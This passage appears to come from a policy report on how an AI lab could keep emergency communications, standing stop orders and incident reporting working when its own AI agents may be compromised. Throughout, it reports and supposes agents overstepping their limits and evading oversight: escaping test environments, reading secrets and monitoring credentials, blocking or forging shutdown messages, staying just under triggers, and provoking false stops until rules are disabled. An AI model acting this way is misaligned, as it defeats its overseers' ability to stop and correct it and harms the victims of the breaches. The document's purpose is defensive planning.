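Continuity planners usually know who the enemy is and assume it is outside. Many of FEMA's requirements make sense only if the surviving people and machines are trustworthy, although FEMA tells agencies to keep their plans from adversaries and its directive covers compromised software and networks. Four of these requirements would cause trouble for the lab.

The first is the rule for changing channels. Under FEMA's version of a PACE plan, staff try each channel in order "until contact can be established". After a hurricane, staff have succeeded once they make contact, but in the Friday case the agents may be able to read the first channel that works, and whoever answers may be an impostor.

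FEMA also wants alternate sites to provide the systems and configurations that staff use every day, which helps people get back to work after a fire. But if agents have administrator rights at headquarters, an exact copy of its systems will probably give them the same rights at the alternate site. A hot site that copies data continuously could also receive false records within seconds. The lab needs at least one site that can stop the agents without using a copy of its normal systems.

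Automatic notification has a similar weakness. FEMA alerts agencies' staff by email, telephone and text message, and staff can confirm by any of these. An agent with access to a staff member's email could confirm in that person's name, and the response leader would believe the person was on the way. Requiring replies to include a code from a printed card would prevent this.

Fourth, succession protects an organisation whose leader is missing, but an adversary can make a leader appear to be missing by blocking their calls. If the next person on the list is easier to deceive or uses a compromised phone, the adversary gains from the change. The lab should therefore send somebody to the leader's home if there is time, and require the successor to pass the same identity checks.

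Speed is also a problem. FEMA gives many agencies up to 12 hours to resume essential work at another site. The July agents needed roughly that long to gain administrator access at Hugging Face. A continuity plan that met FEMA's standard could therefore start operating at about the time similar agents gained administrator access.

The older systems' teleprinters, paper codes and shortwave radios have little or no software, so an AI agent has few ways to reach them. Their designers didn't plan this advantage. A lab that copies the procedures but replaces the equipment with apps and cloud services loses most of this protection.

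### Can AI labs and cloud providers enrol?

Some private companies can use the US services. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists as eligible private organisations whose missions are essential to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Eligibility* also covers critical infrastructure companies that perform important emergency functions. An older DHS page, *GETS Eligibility*, lists computer centres among the typical locations, along with 911 centres and power stations.

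A cloud provider that hosts hospitals or government systems therefore has a strong case for subscriptions. An AI lab has a less obvious case, but it could argue that the people who can halt its agents perform an emergency function, because a control incident at the lab might spread to infrastructure elsewhere. That argument would justify perhaps ten subscriptions for those people, but not one for every executive. It is uncertain whether CISA would accept it.

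Staff may also be able to apply through InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies. InfraGard National invites its members to apply for GETS and WPS free of charge. TSP takes more preparation because an organisation has to choose which lines matter most. FEMA tells federal agencies to request restoration priority before an outage, and a lab that qualifies should do the same for the line to its data centre. Organisations don't need special status to use FEMA's planning advice, since FEMA (2024) wrote its Continuity Guidance Circular for private companies as well as governments.

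SHARES accepts critical infrastructure organisations, according to CISA's *SHARES FAQs*. The cable television industry has shown how a whole sector can join. Its engineering society, SCTE, explains the requirements to operators in *United States Department of Homeland Security SHARES Overview* (2017). A lab would also need a radio, an antenna and somebody who can use them.

But SHARES messages must go to a federal body, so the lab could use the network to warn the government but not to give its cloud provider an order. The network is also meant for times when normal communications are "destroyed or unavailable". On the Friday night, the telephones are still working, so the engineer would have to persuade a radio operator that they are unusable because an AI system may control them.

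## What should be decided before the emergency?

If the cloud provider already knew what to do when the lab stopped answering, the engineer wouldn't have to persuade a radio operator of anything. When people make decisions beforehand, they have fewer messages to send over a channel they may not be able to trust. An adversary on the network can't block or forge an order that the provider already has on paper. An earlier agreement may also be the most dependable way to coordinate, since no exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can make two parties certain that both will act.

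People who write orders before an emergency don't know what will happen in it. Advance decisions therefore work best for a few questions that will come up in almost any incident, such as who may stop the agents, what happens if nobody answers, and who may start them again.

### Standing orders and deputies

A standing order needs a trigger that the recipient can observe without help. "If the agents become dangerous" is a poor trigger for the provider's night desk, because the desk would have to ask the lab. A trigger based on whether a message has arrived is better, because the desk can check that itself. The order below is an invented example.

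| Part of the order | What the lab and the provider agree |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two hourly check-ins in a row arrive without a valid code or not at all, and nobody on the printed list answers within 30 minutes |
| Action | Pause every machine that runs the lab's agents and cut its network connections |
| Exception | The lab's customer service switches to an older model that can't use software tools |
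| Who may act | The night desk's duty manager, or the deputy on the same shift |
| End | Two of the lab's four approvers pass the identity checks and ask for a restart |

No list of triggers will cover everything, so somebody also needs the authority to act on their own judgement. In the Friday case the engineer has the evidence, but only the executives can order a shutdown. The lab could let the security engineer on duty pause the agents for up to four hours, and leave longer stops to the executives and their named deputies. The provider needs a list of these people and the limits on what each can order, or its night desk will reasonably refuse their requests.

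The July incident shows how a delay can lead to harm. According to OpenAI, the alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, a pause would have been due at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets.

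But responders connected that alert with ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. The authority to pause therefore has to cover a whole group of machines when nobody can tell which one is responsible. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations of a given type across the company. It is also developing a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond, which amounts to a standing order that software carries out.

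A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market, The Next Web (2026) reports. Both powers work through orders, so they don't help when orders can't get through. The US bill would also require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models, which a standing order depends on too.

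### Authority to stop as well as to start

A lab may have decided who can give its agents more freedom without deciding who can take it away. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps of this kind. It draws on published safety frameworks, risk reports and similar documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the relevant Californian and EU law, to describe how a generic lab governs the agents that write its code. A 21-row table based on this description lists, for each action, which person or system takes it, what it affects, and how that person or system learns the result.

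In one row, a senior safety officer may approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Another covers pausing or restricting a model, or handing its work to a weaker trusted model or to people, if confidence in the original model drops. The public documents don't name anyone for that task. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that a named authority can expand a deployment but none can contract it.

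Their own table also gives the safety officer "scaling decisions", which can include restricting deployment, so the contrast is a little less sharp. The clearest gap is in who acts when a model already in use suddenly looks untrustworthy, as in the Friday case.

The study can't show that labs have nobody in this role, since a lab may have appointed someone without saying so publicly. It also doesn't describe any real company. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could produce a different table from the same documents. OpenAI's report gives some support from inside one lab, since in August 2026 the company was still clarifying who decides to pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

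Carlucci and colleagues described how an organisation's own procedure could delay a correct order to stop an agent until it was too late. A lab can reduce that delay by letting one person pause the agents, while requiring two people to restart them.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain's nuclear missile submarines carry the clearest example of orders to follow when contact is lost. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine's commander, saying what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country and killed everyone in authority. According to Forces News, each letter lies unread in a safe inside another safe. Andy Burnham had to write a set after becoming prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность*, 2026). Officials destroy the previous prime minister's letters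 without opening them.

The letter is thought to contain one of four orders: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. The government has never confirmed this list, though the defence ministry acknowledged in 2015 that the letters exist. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office said it held information about the options but would not release it (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*).

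In 1983, a commander would open a letter from the head of the fleet if there had been an obvious nuclear attack on Britain or if all naval communications from Britain had stopped for four hours. That letter gave the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter. Today's commanders reportedly check several signals, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes multiple paths, frequencies and fallback systems for the prime minister's orders, so silence on all of them would be much stronger evidence of disaster than silence on one.

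The United States chose a different default. Holland (1988), a retired US admiral, wrote that American nuclear weapons could not be used without a positive command from the president or a successor, so they would be ineffective if communications failed. An enemy could disarm such a force by cutting its communications. The British arrangement avoids that weakness, but an enemy who faked the silence might cause a commander to open the letter and launch.

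A lab can copy several features of the British system. The commander doesn't have to authenticate the letter during the crisis, because trusted people delivered it beforehand and it has been in the safe since. The provider could keep the lab's order in the same way. A lab can also accept a weaker trigger than a navy can, because pausing a machine, unlike launching a missile, can be undone.

More people will know the contents of the lab's order than know what a prime minister has written, because the night desk has to read and practise it. The lab should still keep the order off its network, because agents that know the exact trigger can try to stay just short of it, for example by letting every second check-in through.

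### Stop, continue or fall back

The lab and its provider have to choose a default for each system in case contact fails or nobody can verify an order.

| Default | Where it fits | What an adversary gains by blocking messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Training runs, evaluations, agents that work inside the lab | It can cause needless pauses |
| Continue | Systems whose failure would hurt people at once and that have no substitute | It can keep a dangerous system running |
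| Fall back to a reduced service | Customer products, hospital scheduling, anything a simpler system or people can do for a while | It can make the service worse |

An agent that runs until it is ordered to stop can keep running by blocking the order, while one that stops by default would have to forge permission to run. Stopping by default is easier to secure because cryptography can protect against forgery but can't ensure that a message arrives.

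Some designs would build this default into the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a US research organisation, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but the center says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, likewise argues that a compromised automatic shutdown mechanism should result in disconnection.

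A reduced service has to be ready in advance. The older model must already be installed, with its own keys, on machines that the suspected agents can't reach. If people are to take over instead, they need to remember how to do the work. A hospital that has used AI to schedule operations for three years may no longer have anyone who can schedule them on paper.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after the July incident, while research and customer products continued. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI had not lost contact with any of its systems.

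### How likely must an emergency be?

Suppose a needless stop costs *C*, failing to stop in a real emergency costs *H*, and the chance that the emergency is real is *p*. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the cost is wasted only if there is no emergency. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

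*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a needless stop costs $10 million and a missed emergency costs $1,000 million, the lab should stop when the chance of an emergency is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is $9.8 million for stopping and $20 million for continuing, so the lab should stop even though there is a 98% chance that the alarm is false.

Stopping a hospital system may itself do serious harm. If stopping it unnecessarily does half as much harm as missing an emergency, the threshold for stopping is a 33% probability of an emergency (0.5/1.5).

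The next step is to estimate how likely an emergency is when the provider hears nothing. Suppose an emergency occurs on one night in 10,000, and in half of those emergencies the agents cut every channel between the lab and the provider. Ordinary faults cut every channel on one night in 1,000. Over 20,000 nights, the provider would see about one silence caused by agents and 20 caused by faults. The chance that a silence means an emergency is 1 in 21, or about 5%. That is high enough to justify pausing the lab's training runs, but far too low to justify stopping the hospital system.

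If the provider listened on only one channel, and that channel failed on one night in 50, ordinary failures would cause about 400 silences for each one caused by an emergency. The chance that a silence meant an emergency would be about 0.25%, too low to justify stopping either system. The trigger should therefore require several independent channels to fail.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on *H*. If *H*, the cost of a missed emergency, were $100 million instead of $1,000 million, the threshold for the training runs would rise to 9%, and silence alone would no longer justify a pause. In the Friday case, the engineer also has evidence of unexplained administrator rights, which would make an emergency much more likely than silence alone would.

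Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that, for society as a whole, the damage needed to justify a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. The formula gives nearly the same answer when *C* is much smaller than *H*. The threshold is then close to *C*/*H*, so doubling the damage done by stopping roughly doubles the evidence required.

### When the adversary wants a stop

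If machines must stop when communications go silent, anyone who can cut off a lab's communications, such as a rival company or a hostile state, could halt its work at will. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that a mandatory kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

With the lab's figures, the rule is worth having only if it causes no more than 100 needless stops for each emergency it prevents. For the hospital, the limit is two. People would probably disable the rule long before the hundredth false stop. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff who are under pressure to be productive and tired of alerts may gradually remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. This pattern comes from a model of how a lab works, not from observation. But they also cite OpenAI's figure of about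 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months from monitoring its coding agents, or nearly seven a day. If a rule paused work after each of those alerts, people would switch it off within a month. An agent could also deliberately cause false stops until somebody switched the rule off.

*Local confirmation* would prevent many false stops. Before acting, the duty manager looks for a sign of trouble that doesn't depend on the lost channels, such as a separate meter showing unusual traffic from the lab's machines. Suppose the manager finds such a sign in 90% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. Finding one then raises the chance that the silence means an emergency from 5% to 31%, still just short of the hospital's threshold. The check is worthless if the adversary can also change the meter reading.

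The lab can also make the first response cheaper by stopping agents in stages. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. If the first stage costs $100,000 instead of $10 million, the lab can tolerate 10,000 needless stops for each emergency prevented. The first stage should cover every agent, so that none is warned while still running. It should also be easy to reverse, such as cutting network access or suspending the machines. Later stages can replace keys and switch off the power.

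With *time limits*, a pause ends after, say, four hours unless somebody renews it. This prevents a broken telephone line from halting the lab for a week, but it also lets an adversary get the agents restarted by blocking messages for four hours. A better rule for the lab's agents would require somebody to travel to the provider after four hours and settle the matter in person. Automatic expiry suits systems where a long stop is more dangerous than a restart.

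Training runs and live services can have different defaults for when messages are blocked. If research halts but customers keep at least a reduced service, an adversary can disrupt less by blocking messages. However, a dangerous agent then has a reason to move to whichever system keeps running. Different defaults work only if the live service has its own machines and credentials and runs a model that responders still trust.

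Together these measures answer the objection fairly well for training runs, where a pause mostly costs money. They don't justify stopping a hospital system on silence alone, which should fall back to reduced service instead. The lab also has to protect the rule. It could require the same two approvals to suspend the rule as to restart the agents, and investigate the cause of every false stop.

### Why early action matters

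Gruetzemacher's framework covers only catastrophic incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It first divides them by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Responders can plan for the extremely costly cases, but by definition no response works in the impossible ones, so people can only act beforehand to keep incidents from reaching that point.

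Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an *accidental* loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or in ways nobody intended, without trying to defeat anyone. This calls for circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against its operators. People have to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

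The measures come in three classes:

| Class | What people shut down |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility, such as one data centre |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the network |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity |

Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require shutting down only two or three data centres. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre will probably involve many copies or many agents, so containing it suddenly becomes much more disruptive. He calls the short period just before this the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped control but still depends on machines that people can identify. A pause at that point may cost one lab some money, but a day later the same protection might require cutting off a whole region.

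Suppose that waiting raises the possible harm from $1 billion to $100 billion and the cost of a stop from $10 million to $10 billion. Under the threshold formula, the certainty responders need before a stop is worthwhile then rises from 1% to 9%, even though the possible harm is a hundred times greater. If the incident becomes impossible to control, no stop will help, however certain they are.

This reasoning can go too far. If *H* includes the permanent loss of human control, almost any suspicion exceeds the threshold, and following the formula would keep the lab's agents switched off for good. Early action is practical only if the first step causes little disruption, which is another reason to prepare a pause that the lab can easily reverse.

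It also doesn't extend to the most drastic measures. Gruetzemacher says that class 2 shutdowns need very strong verification and approval at the highest political level, since they could affect billions of people. Yet he suggests that if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure, protocols may be needed for defaulting to such a shutdown "without receipt of other directives". Silence is a poor basis for that decision, because an ordinary communications failure could set off a catastrophe, and a needless shutdown would do almost as much harm as the emergency itself.

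Gruetzemacher's framework is theoretical. It leaves out how to detect an incident or verify that it is real, and he acknowledges that it doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. The July agents fit neither description well, because they got around partial fixes but apparently weren't trying to defeat the staff. The engineer in the Friday case can't tell which it is, so the lab's standing order should work for both accidents and adversaries. The pause should take effect quickly and last until two approvers have evidence that the agents, their copies and their keys are under control.

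## Who must be able to reach whom?

The lab's two approvers can vouch only for machines they can inspect. If agents have stolen another company's keys or left a copy of themselves on its servers, somebody has to tell that company. A rival lab may need to look for the same behaviour in its own agents, and a government agency may need to warn hospitals and grid companies. Many of these organisations will never have spoken to each other.

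### The contacts a serious incident needs

For each link, responders need a contact who will answer and can act, and an out-of-band channel on which both sides have already verified each other.

| Link | What has to get across | Contacts and channels known to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Within the lab | The evidence and the decision to stop | On-call staff; any reserve channel is an internal matter |
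| Lab to cloud provider | An order to halt machines | Customer support and account managers; private contracts may add more |
| Lab to victim | Which systems and keys the agents reached | The victim's published security address, if it has one |
| Lab to rival lab | What to look for, and which shared suppliers are at risk | Information sharing through an industry body |
| Company to government | What happened and who may be in danger | Official reporting routes |
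| Government to operators | What to disconnect or watch | Public alerts, priority telephone services, shared radio |
| State to state | That an incident is not a deliberate attack | Military and nuclear hotlines made for other crises |

Knowing whom to contact doesn't guarantee a trustworthy channel. A lab can write to a victim's security address, but the victim can't tell from the email whether the lab sent it. Labs and cloud providers may have better private arrangements, and they have good reason not to publish a telephone number for halting a data centre.

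The link to a victim is the hardest to prepare because nobody knows beforehand who the victim will be. In July, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among labs, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. An emergency call differs from both because the caller needs an answer within minutes.

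The workshop also covered information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement makes it easier for one lab to warn another, but someone must still be awake to receive a warning sent at night and be able to check who sent it. A lab might also suspect that a rival's request to pause is a commercial trick, or that the rival's AI agents sent it.

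A central desk would reduce the number of keys to deliver and guard. If 20 organisations each shared keys only with the desk, they would need 20 sets instead of 190. A second, independent desk would bring the total to 40. But anyone who took over a desk could forge warnings to all its members. The lab should therefore keep a direct link to its cloud provider, where minutes matter most, and use the desks for organisations it rarely contacts.

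### What the October guidance asks of labs

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the most detailed official advice on these contacts. The table lists its ten practices, and the last column is an interpretation of whom a lab would have to reach to carry out each one.

| Stage | Practices | Whom the lab has to reach |
|---|---|---|
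| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Staff and outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | On-call staff |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | People who control the machines |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | People who can approve a restart |
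| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Victims, agencies and everyone else |

The technical controls would make some calls unnecessary. The agencies want labs to use disposable machines where possible, restrict agents to the intended ways of communicating with each other, and route any network access through a monitored gateway. They tell labs to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. The July agents did this when they turned a package server into a message board.

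To prepare, labs should define the signs of a control incident, score its severity, hold drills and work with outside auditors. But the agencies list severity scores among areas for future work, so labs don't yet have a common scale. If one lab reports a "level 3" incident and another calls the same behaviour "moderate", an agency receiving both reports can't easily compare their urgency.

The fourth practice, securing the monitors, protects the alert that starts a response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July, agents at OpenAI read the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. An agent that can use such credentials might be able to stop an alert from reaching the on-call staff, who would then have no reason to call anyone.

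For shutdowns, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a control policy that specifies responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Labs should also build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly.

CyberScoop reports that the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. This makes sense for a restart, which can wait until morning. For a pause, executives would do better to approve it in advance through the control policy.

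NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices, but adoption is voluntary. Its recommendation to notify a victim or an agency therefore does not oblige any lab to do so.

### The criticism that victims are neglected

The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 does concern affected parties, and under the guidance labs should also create channels through which outsiders can report control incidents. But the guidance addresses the organisations that run the agents, so a victim's protection depends largely on what the lab notices and decides to do.

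An inbound channel is useful only to a victim who knows which lab to call. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. A victim in that position would have to contact every lab that might be involved and reveal details of the attack to labs that had nothing to do with it.

A central desk could match a victim with the right lab without showing everyone the evidence. The victim would send the desk fingerprints of the stolen keys, and each lab would send fingerprints of any keys found among its agents' files. Because a good key is long and random, nobody can work it out from its fingerprint. A match would show that the victim and the lab had found the same key, and the desk could introduce them. This works only if the lab has found the agents' files, which OpenAI did on 20 July. The desk should keep the fingerprints off any network the agents can reach, since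 agents that recognised the keys they had stolen would learn that the victim had noticed the theft.

There may be many victims. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. A lab can't set up a reserve channel with every possible victim, so it needs a way to contact strangers.

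A victim who doesn't know the lab will probably take the first call for a scam. "Our AI agents are in your systems, please change these keys" sounds like a criminal trying to cause panic, and an agent could make such a call itself. The lab should not ask for passwords or send links. It can tell the victim to call back on the number published on the lab's website, or ask a government agency the victim already knows to confirm the warning. If the agents may control the website, only confirmation through the agency is safe.

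The victim then needs to know what the agents reached and when, whether they are still running, and what evidence to preserve. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and require labs to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked the agents to do. That would help victims reconstruct an attack afterwards, but publishing traces during the incident could show the agents what responders know.

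Critics cited by CyberScoop also say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident-response firms. The research organisations know more about how models behave. A large response firm is more likely to have staff on duty at night and existing contacts at the affected organisations, so a lab could reasonably use both.

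### Duties to report

Where the guidance is voluntary, several laws require a report. Their deadlines vary from a day to more than two weeks.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force |
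| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act |
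| CIRCIA, a US law on infrastructure | Operators, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Rule not yet final |

Under SB 53, reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Friday case might meet neither condition at first, because the engineer knows only that the agents have unexplained rights. The 24-hour notice goes to an authority that can deal with the danger, such as the police.

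The European reporting deadlines depend on the harm. The Code of Practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model was the main driver of the July attack, so the law may not have required a report about that model.

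These rules mainly help governments oversee companies and learn from incidents, and they are too slow for coordinating an emergency response. If a 15-day deadline had started on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their incidents, a report on 4 August would have been on time, but it would have come six days after OpenAI found and shut down the last known checkpoint.

Cyber incident reporting by infrastructure operators is moving from voluntary to mandatory under a law that Congress passed in 2022 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA planned to finalize the rule in September but missed that date. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, and that CISA had meanwhile expanded its reporting form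 to record attackers' methods in more detail.

By early December, Congress had not enacted any of the bills to regulate frontier AI, so the duties specific to AI developers came from the states and the EU.

### Could an agent forge or intercept a report?

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report incidents. Public access helps victims and worried employees, but it also means the office can't assume that every report in a lab's name is genuine. The deadlines in the other laws don't help an agency verify who sent a report either, and it has to do that before acting on the report.

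If the lab reports through a web form, an agent that controls the engineer's laptop can change "agents still active" to "agents contained" before the browser encrypts the report. It can then show the engineer a false confirmation page. Email has the same weakness, and the agent may also be able to read or delete the agency's reply.

The lab should send the report from a clean device and confirm it by telephone, using a number from a printed list. The agency's officer can read back the key facts, such as whether the agents are still running and who is in danger. For a long report, the lab and the officer can compare fingerprints of the report instead, but a short fingerprint is unsafe. Within minutes, software could try four billion slightly altered reports, enough to make a match with an eight-character fingerprint likely. A 20-character fingerprint has about 10 to the power of 24 possible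 values, which makes such a search infeasible.

The officer also has to verify the caller's identity. An agency could register two or three contacts at each lab, hold sealed codes for them, and call back before passing on a warning. The agency should still log a report it can't verify and look for other evidence, since the sender may be an honest employee who has lost access to everything else. But it shouldn't tell a hospital to disconnect anything based on that report alone.

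Blocking is harder to detect from the agency's side, because an agency that expects no report won't notice that one is missing. The lab should therefore insist on a spoken receipt over the reserve phone, and send someone to the agency's nearest office if it doesn't get one.

### From government to operators

A warning that reaches an agency still has to reach the operators who can act on it. Under the United States' 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. CISA, which now does the department's part, published a draft update to the plan in December 2024 and had not finalised it by mid-2025.

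That division assumes an attacker and a victim. In a control incident, the lab may be both the source of the attack and the only organisation that knows how to stop it. FBI agents might treat its staff as suspects or witnesses while CISA needs to reach them by phone. The government would do better to name one official to speak to the lab, so that its engineers don't have to explain the logs to four agencies.

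The federal AI Action Plan, as quoted in NIST's workshop slides, calls for adding AI incidents to existing response plans. This is practical because operators already know whom to call at CISA or the FBI. But in November 2026, NIST still listed incident information sharing as an area for future work.

Operators also want legal protection when they share what they know. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that leading infrastructure associations asked Congress in November to renew the existing programme for another ten years. Without such protection, a company's lawyers might want to review each warning before it went out, and that review could take longer than the attack.

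Somani and colleagues place these contacts within a wider plan for loss of control. Detection now depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and independent evaluators check little of this. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detection, better benchmarks and more information sharing, including tracking computing resources. If the government knew which data centres could run a copy of the lab's model, it could call those first. Copies of openly released models are harder to find, because anyone can run and modify them with little oversight.

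Somani and colleagues want lab employees to have disclosure channels, with protection for whistleblowers. These channels would matter in the Friday case if no executive answered, or if one told the engineer to forget about it. Somani and colleagues also want developers, government AI safety institutes and other departments to strengthen links across sectors and borders. They warn that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough to contain an incident.

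### Between states

AI agents can operate outside the country where a lab started them. If they attack a foreign power grid from rented machines, the foreign government may think the lab's country launched the attack. An early message could prevent retaliation and help the two governments stop the agents, if the recipient believes it.

China's national emergency plan, which the government revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks to monitor. Separate rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to report them within four. The rules cover faults as well as attacks, so they would probably apply if an AI agent damaged a network without anyone instructing it to.

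Chinese companies can submit these reports by a dedicated phone line, website, WeChat, email or fax. Having several routes makes a report harder to block, but the phone call and the fax may still travel over the same carrier as the email. An hour also leaves very little time to verify a sender. The Chinese system should produce earlier warnings than SB 53, but also more reports that turn out to be wrong.

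The United States and China have discussed AI, but their talks have not created an emergency line for it. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but a link does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

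A hotline for AI incidents could copy the Moscow–Washington hotline's written messages and regular tests, but it would need different people at each end, including a technical desk with authority to share evidence. A president can promise that an attack was unintended, but the foreign government will also want server addresses, times and file fingerprints that its own engineers can check. Since those details could reveal how a government monitors networks or what a lab's model can do, the two sides should agree beforehand on a short list they are willing to exchange.

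An agent might try to start a conflict by sending a false confession or accusation over such a line. The desks should therefore use dedicated devices and treat every message as a claim to check. Checking may be quick if both governments can see the same attack in their own records, but some incidents will leave evidence in only one country.

### How widely to warn

Everyone in danger would want to know at once, but each extra recipient adds a mailbox or laptop that the agents may be reading. If each recipient has a 2% chance of exposing the warning, the risk of exposure is about 10% with five recipients and about 55% with 40.

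Suppose agents are costing 40 companies $20,000 an hour each, or $800,000 an hour in total. A warning would let the companies stop these losses immediately, but if it leaked, the agents would evade the shutdown and do another $10 million of damage. If the chance of a leak is about 55%, the expected cost of warning everyone is about $5.5 million. If the lab can stop the agents in three hours, waiting costs only $2.4 million, so the lab should wait. If it needs 12 hours, waiting costs $9.6 million, so the lab should warn the companies now.

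The lab could also warn a few companies first. Suppose ten of the companies suffer three-quarters of the losses. Warning only those ten carries an 18% risk of exposure, with an expected cost of about $1.8 million, and saves more than it costs if the shutdown is more than about three hours away. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure where lives are at risk. The lab should immediately warn any hospital whose equipment the agents can reach.

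Responders can reduce the conflict by telling victims what they need to know and leaving out what would help the agents. A victim needs to know which keys to replace and which systems to isolate, but not that the provider will halt the agents at 02:00 or how the lab discovered them. Even a bare warning can alert the agents, since they may notice when 40 companies change their keys within ten minutes. If the danger allows a delay, the lab can ask the companies to act at the moment of the shutdown.

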